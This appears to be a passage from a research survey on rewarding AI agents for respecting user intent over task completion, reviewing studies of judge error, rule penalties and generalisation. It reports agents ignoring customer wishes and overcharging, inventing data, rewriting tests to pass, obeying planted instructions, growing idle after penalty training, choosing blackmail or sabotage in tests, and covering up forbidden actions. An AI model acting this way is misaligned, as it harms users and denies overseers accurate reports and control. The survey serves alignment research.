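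Another option is to keep the strict reward and change when the model sees each prompt. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) applies this to visual Sudoku, where one wrong digit spoils the solution. Partial credit for correct digits reinforced answers that satisfied local constraints but broke global ones. The method instead estimates the model's success rate on each puzzle and postpones the ones that are still too hard. Guo and colleagues filtered their instructions by difficulty for a similar reason. Both approaches leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged, but puzzles postponed by AdaC-GRPO can return once the model improves.

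Developers can also introduce the reward terms in stages. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) first trains a model to follow a format, answer correctly and judge its own answer, then teaches it to revise answers in a second stage. The format reward is a product of five checks. Verma recommends starting with imitation of good examples, adding partial credit if the reward is stuck at zero, and adding a correctness gate once the model starts to exploit the combined reward.

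Training with an intent gate could follow the same sequence, with the agent imitating compliant solutions before reinforcement learning begins. If the agent then respected the user's intent in 90% of rollouts, and both respected it and completed the task in 36%, 97% of groups of eight would contain a full success. Base credit would no longer be needed to provide a reward in groups without one, but it would still be needed to rank an honest failure above an attempt that rewrites the tests.

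## Can intent be judged well enough to outrank the task in agent training?

Any rule that puts user intent first needs an intent score reliable enough to justify that priority. Judging whether an agent followed the user's intent when it rebooked flights, sent payments or edited a company's code is much harder than checking a required format or a length limit. The judge has to follow a long exchange, work out what the user asked for and allowed, and compare that with what the agent did and said. Agent tasks like these are also where finishing the job and obeying the user conflict most visibly.

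### Successes that break the user's instructions

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined runs that the benchmark τ-bench had scored as successes. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated retail and airline customers under a written company policy. A run succeeds mainly if the company's database ends up in the correct state.

In one run, a simulated customer wanted to cancel a ticket because of a family emergency. She told the agent, which ran on GPT-5, that she did not want a transfer to a human under any circumstances. The agent called the transfer tool anyway and resumed helping her only after she objected. The run counted as a success because her reservation stayed unchanged, as the policy required. This success was partly accidental, because she later agreed to buy a new ticket but ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book it. The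 booking would have been legitimate, but the run would have failed the benchmark because the database had changed.

To screen out such runs, Cao and colleagues multiplied the success score by six yes-or-no checks. Four concern policy and honesty: whether the agent followed company policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data accurately. The other two are whether it respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. GPT-5 judged all six. The table gives the results for three models from 2025, with four attempts at each task.

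| Model and domain | Success | Success, all checks passed | Success in all four attempts | Same, all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

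Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the successes failed at least one check. The checks also changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral's model beat Kimi on plain success but fell well behind it once violations counted.

Misstated policies, invented data and forbidden actions were far more common among these violations than disobedience toward the customer. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and found that ignored wishes and unanswered questions made up only 10.8% of GPT-5's errors, 6.3% of Mistral's and 2.2% of Kimi's. The categories overlap, though. In one Kimi run, the customer asked for a refund to a travel certificate, the system rejected the certificate, and the agent switched to a gift card without asking. The judge recorded this as a breach of policy, but the decision was also the customer's to make.

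Mistral's airline results suggest that the ordinary success check already catches many failures of intent. The agent failed the check on the customer's wishes in 26% of all runs. Only six of its 63 flagged successes involved ignored wishes or unanswered questions, and those six were about 3% of all runs. Most of the other runs that failed the wishes check must therefore have failed the task as well. The six successes are dangerous for training because a reward for task success alone would reinforce them. In one, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209.

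### Penalties for rule violations

If a program can detect a violation, a developer can penalize it during training. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) checks each action against fixed rules as the agent works. If an action breaks a rule, the penalty applies only to that action's tokens. An action that fulfills an obligation, such as looking up a record before changing it, earns a small credit. The method normalizes these scores separately from the outcome reward and then adds the two, so it is a weighted sum that assigns penalties and credits more precisely.

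In simulated system administration and customer service, the rules required agents to verify a precondition before acting, to read before changing anything, and not to repeat a request that had just been refused. Agents trained on the outcome alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every run. With the penalties, violations fell to near zero while success stayed high, for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

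The result partly held in a more realistic setting, TerminalBench, where agents run real commands in a terminal. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with penalties committed 0.66 violations per run, compared with 3.71 for one trained on the outcome alone. It also took about 13 productive actions per run instead of four, so the penalties had not made it passive. But it solved only 9.7% of the tasks, and the outcome-only model solved only 12.2%, so this test is weak evidence about agents capable enough to exploit a shortcut.

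Li and Shi conclude that a penalty helps under four conditions. It must target a specific action that a program can detect, not a lack of progress. The outcome reward must remain the main reason to act. The compliant alternative should earn a credit. The agent must also try that alternative often enough to be rewarded for it, which may require a few demonstrations at the start. When they trained a theorem-proving model with only a penalty for errors, success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors.

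Airline customer service on a τ-bench-style test was the exception. Li and Shi first used generic rules, such as confirming before a risky call. These rules had little to do with what earned the outcome reward, and the easiest way to obey them was to never make a risky call. The agent stopped doing useful work within a handful of training steps.

Rules drawn from the airline's procedures avoided the collapse. One rule required the agent to look up a reservation before modifying it. A correct modification needs that lookup anyway, so rewarding compliance also encouraged progress on the task. A second set of rules covered the content of the policy, such as the ban on changing basic economy tickets. The agent learned the task with either set, but on average neither did better than training on the outcome alone.

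Li and Shi explain that "what is missing is intent, which is the reward itself." A rule can establish which changes the airline permits, but not which of them this customer wants. A rule that captured what the customer wants would amount to a specification of the task.

Intent therefore has two parts that call for different treatment. One is the goal, such as moving the right passenger to the right flight, where the intent term and the task term largely measure the same thing. The other is the limits on how the agent may reach the goal, such as not transferring the customer or not editing the tests. Ranking intent above the task makes a difference for these limits because an agent can break them and still finish the task. A program is also more often able to check the limits than the goal.

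### Training on runs that succeed without violations

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, writes the reward for a run as

r = u − λv

where u is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, v is the number of forbidden actions, and λ is the penalty for each. An honest failure earns 0, and a success with one violation earns 1 − λ. This reward passes the priority test only if λ is greater than 1.

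Yu did not train on this number directly, so did not have to choose a value for λ. One version of the method followed the logic of the product by keeping only the runs with u = 1 and v = 0 and training the model to imitate them. A comparison version kept every successful run, including those with violations.

The experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, travel and office work while attackers plant instructions in the data it reads. A program checked each action against a short security policy. One rule blocks a payment to a recipient the user never named and the account has never dealt with. Such rules are a reasonable stand-in for what the user authorized.

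The filter made little difference. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model committed a violation in 37.2% of test runs before training, 30.8% after imitating all successes, and 28.8% after imitating only the successes without violations. The two-point gap between the last two figures is no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the filtered version. Only 71 of the 570 successful training runs contained a violation, so there was also little to filter. In 26 of those 71, the program had wrongly blocked something the user had requested.

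The violating runs, which the filter discards, produced a much larger improvement. Yu trained the filtered model further to prefer a clean success over a rejected run for the same task, and varied which runs it had to reject. The table shows averages over three repetitions.

| Rejected runs | Test runs with a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (filtered imitation only) | 28.8% | 40.2% |
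| Failures without a violation | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| Any failures (55% had a violation) | 20.2% | 45.1% |
| Runs with a violation | 10.3% | 39.9% |

The product reward discourages honest failures as strongly as violations. But in the second row, the model did not become any more compliant when training rejected honest failures.

None of these versions tested whether intent can outrank the task, because the preferred run was always a full success. A developer could test this by adding pairs in which an honest failure is preferred to a success with a violation.

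Some of the gain in compliance came from the agent avoiding actions, including permitted ones. On new banking tasks, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. On travel tasks that required the agent to change something, completion fell from 64.3% to zero. If nearly every payment in the training data is a violation, the model learns to avoid payments. Yu found that a model can learn when an action is allowed only if it sees that action in both permitted and forbidden contexts, and even this was not always enough.

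In airline customer service, a preference-trained agent stopped changing bookings altogether. It still passed 31.7% of its 60 conversations, presumably because the right response to many of the requests is to leave the booking alone. Base credit can encourage this kind of idleness, but here it appeared without any base credit.

The share of successful runs found to break a rule depends heavily on what the judge looks for. Cao and colleagues found high violation rates, but in Yu's airline data, only 10 of 189 successes without a live safeguard broke a rule. Yu's rules cover what the agent did to bookings, while Cao and colleagues also counted what it told the customer. The two studies also used different models, and Yu cites runs by another model in which 17 of 98 successes broke a rule.

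### How much judge error each rule can tolerate

Suppose a judge wrongly passes a share f of the runs that break the user's instructions. Under a product, a run that completes the task but breaks the instructions receives the full reward of 1 with probability f and nothing otherwise, for an average of f. A run that follows the instructions but fails the task always receives nothing. The product therefore rewards the first run more on average whenever f is above zero, even if the judge misses only one violation in a thousand.

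Base credit for respecting intent lets the intent gate tolerate some missed violations. Suppose the credit is 0.1 and the judge never fails an honest run. A run that respects intent but doesn't complete the task earns 0.1. A run that completes the task but violates intent earns 1 if the judge misses the violation and 0 otherwise, so it earns more on average once the judge misses more than 10% of violations. With a credit of 0.5, the judge could miss up to half of them before violations earned more.

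Real judges also fail honest runs. If they do so with probability g, an intent-only run earns b(1 − g), where b is the base credit. The gate keeps its order on average only if

b > f / (1 − g)

If a weighted sum gives intent a weight of w and the task a weight of 1, the intent-only run earns w(1 − g) and the task-only run earns wf + 1. The intent-only run earns more only if w > 1/(1 − f − g). Both kinds of error raise this threshold equally, whereas the gate is more sensitive to missed violations.

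Rosset and colleagues measured both error rates for three judges of agents that operate websites. They used two sets of human-labeled runs, 140 labeled in-house and 106 by outside annotators. The verdicts mix intent with completion, but they give an idea of realistic error rates. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas above.

| Judge and data set | Bad runs passed (f) | Good runs failed (g) | Base credit must exceed | Intent weight must exceed |
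|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, in-house | 1% | 32% | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| Universal Verifier, outside | 8% | 31% | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| WebJudge, in-house | 22% | 33% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| WebJudge, outside | 40% | 12% | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| WebVoyager, in-house | 45% | 24% | 0.59 | 3.2 |
| WebVoyager, outside | 60% | 12% | 0.68 | 3.6 |

A base credit of 0.1 would be enough for the best judge on the first data set, but not on the second. There the judge passes only 8% of bad runs, but it also fails so many good ones that an honest run would earn just 0.069, which is less than 0.08. A sum that gives intent twice the weight of the task would still rank intent first with the Universal Verifier, but not with the other two judges.

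A stronger model can make a judge pass fewer bad runs but fail more good ones. When Rosset and colleagues replaced the model behind WebVoyager with GPT-5.2, it passed 10% of bad in-house runs instead of 45%, but failed 44% of good runs instead of 24%. The change is a net benefit for an intent gate because the base credit the gate needs falls from 0.59 to 0.18.

GRPO changes these thresholds because it compares attempts within a group. Suppose three attempts fail honestly, one rewrites the tests, and the judge always passes the honest ones, which each earn a base credit of 0.1. The rewrite earns 0 if the judge catches it, for an advantage of −1.5, and 1 if the judge misses it, for an advantage of 1.5. If the judge misses a fraction f of rewrites, the rewrite's average advantage is 1.5 × (2f − 1), so training favors it only if f is above 0.5, whatever the size of the base credit. If three of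 the four attempts rewrite the tests and the judge's errors are independent, the threshold falls to about 0.35.

The product reward lacks this protection. When the judge catches the rewrite, all four attempts earn zero and the model learns nothing from the group, but if it misses the rewrite, the rewrite gets an advantage of 1.5. The rewrite's average advantage is therefore 1.5f, so training reinforces it at any error rate above zero.

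These calculations treat f as fixed, but training changes it. Suppose a judge catches 99% of violations and the 1% it misses are all of one kind, such as changes hidden in a configuration file that the judge never opens. For that kind of violation, f is 1. The agent loses reward for every other kind and gains it for this one, so this kind becomes more common and the overall f rises. A developer therefore needs to measure f again during training, on new runs that people have checked.

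Published validation often leaves f unknown. When Cao and colleagues reviewed the successful airline runs that the judge had flagged, they confirmed 94% to 95% of them as real violations, but this doesn't show how many violations the judge missed among the runs it passed. Human labels are imperfect too. The outside annotators agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the Universal Verifier. After reading its reasoning, they reversed 16.6% of their verdicts on success, nearly always from success to failure.

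False alarms may also matter more than the averages suggest. Li and Shi used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own actions in a customer-service setting. It caught every violation that a rule-based program caught, and about 6% of its flags were false. Training with the program's penalties reduced violations to 0.38 per run, but training with the model's own penalties left them at about 0.94, and no task succeeded. Li and Shi blame the false alarms, but their evidence is thin. Success with the program's penalties averaged 33% over three repetitions, with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

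On airline tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model judging itself spotted failures involving intent better than the policy rules did, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.63 against 0.23. As a training reward, however, its judgments drove the agent's task reward to zero, while the rules raised it from 0.10 to 0.35. A judge can therefore be good enough to find problems in finished runs but too weak to use as a training reward. Both of these judges were small, so a much stronger one might do better.

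### What the user said and what the user wanted

A judge that always reads the user's words correctly may still score the wrong thing. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) argues that an agent should use an instruction to work out what the user needs, instead of treating it as a complete description of that need. In the paper's example, a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice.

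Incomplete instructions are common. In 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents, 56% of the first messages left out something the project turned out to need. Users added requirements later, and the agent could have inferred about half of the useful ones from the project itself.

To measure this ability, Liu, Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The first message states at most two of them, but the agent can find evidence for the others in the code, the records or the results of experiments it can run. The table shows the average share of requirements met at the first submission. The prompt told the agent to treat the instruction as complete in the literal condition and as evidence in the next one.

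| Model | Partial instruction, literal | Partial instruction, as evidence | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.9% | 48.8% | 88.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5% | 69.4% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.3% | 66.3% | 94.4% |

All eight frontier models in the study did 16 to 34 points better when they treated the instruction as evidence. Even so, the share of tasks on which they met all five requirements was 53 to 67 points lower than with the full instruction. In 10 of the 100 failed runs reviewed, the model implemented a mistaken belief held by the project's owner even though the records contradicted it.

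An intent term that only compares the result with the user's words would give a full score to an agent that followed the request literally and charged customers twice. Ranking that term above task completion would make the agent worse at serving the user. A judge that assesses the user's purpose, such as IntentCheck, would avoid some of these errors, but it would need access to the payment logs as well as the request.

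The objection applies mainly to the goal, though, and much less to explicit limits. The shop owner's instruction was incomplete, but it didn't forbid the agent to check for duplicate charges. When a customer refuses a transfer, the agent has nothing to infer. A developer can therefore enforce clear prohibitions literally and interpret the goal in light of the evidence. If a prohibition seems to rest on a mistake, the agent can ask. Nayebi's order, which puts deference first, is attractive partly because a program can check whether an agent waited for approval without knowing what the user really wanted.

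An agent that looks beyond its instructions can also go too far. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing a necessary detail from the instructions for each of 89 terminal tasks. The detail is placed in a file or message the agent would normally come across, next to an unrelated instruction, such as one to create a marker file. The agent should use the detail and ignore the unrelated instruction. Its score is the rate at which it solves the task after seeing the detail, multiplied by the rate at which it ignores the unrelated instruction.

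GPT-5.5 solved 73% of the original tasks, the most of the ten models tested. It used 85% of the missing details but ignored only 27% of the unrelated instructions, for a score of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 solved nearly as many tasks, 70%, and scored 72% because it ignored 94% of the unrelated instructions. Being better at finishing tasks evidently doesn't make a model better at telling needed details from unrelated instructions. Defenses against planted instructions didn't solve the problem either, because they also made agents ignore the details they needed.

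Liu, Liu and colleagues built tasks that suggest a way to score underlying intent without a model judge. They start from a task whose requirements are fully known, write an instruction that leaves most of them out, and keep programs that check every requirement. They propose using the same process to produce training data. The process works only where someone can write the requirements down beforehand, and people still have to review each task.

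### From a rank in the reward to a rank in the model

Even if a reward ranks intent first on every training prompt, the trained model may not do so elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied a related problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a strong goal in a fictional setting and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail or sabotage. This resembles a conflict between finishing a task and staying within limits, although the limits were ethical norms rather than a user's instructions.

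They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant never took the unethical option. This lowered the rate of misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. The assistant behaved correctly in both sets of examples, so a score based only on its behavior would have rated them equally.

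In a very different set of examples, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice but takes no action itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the test had lowered the measured misconduct without improving results on the held-out audits.

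Kutasov and colleagues trace much of the original problem to gaps in training. Almost all earlier safety training for Claude 4 used ordinary chat, and its effects did not carry over well to agents that use tools. Adding tool descriptions to the chat exercises substantially reduced misconduct, even though the tools were irrelevant to the requests. A developer who ranks intent first in chat therefore cannot assume the same ranking will hold when the model can send payments.

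Most of these experiments used imitation rather than rewards, though Kutasov and colleagues write that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning. They also found that the improvements from better examples and documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning. None of the experiments compared a sum with a gate or strict priority, so they can't show which rule would generalize best. They suggest that the variety of the training situations and the reasons the model learns may matter as much as the formula.

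Some evidence about direct training is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten measurable problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, Anthropic notes in its summary that the researchers did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That question applies directly to an agent that learns to respect user intent and then trains for months on finishing tasks.

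*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives a less optimistic view from inside Anthropic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have also tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, which would raise the share of violations a judge misses. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a judge that reads the reasoning to learn why an agent broke an instruction has less evidence.
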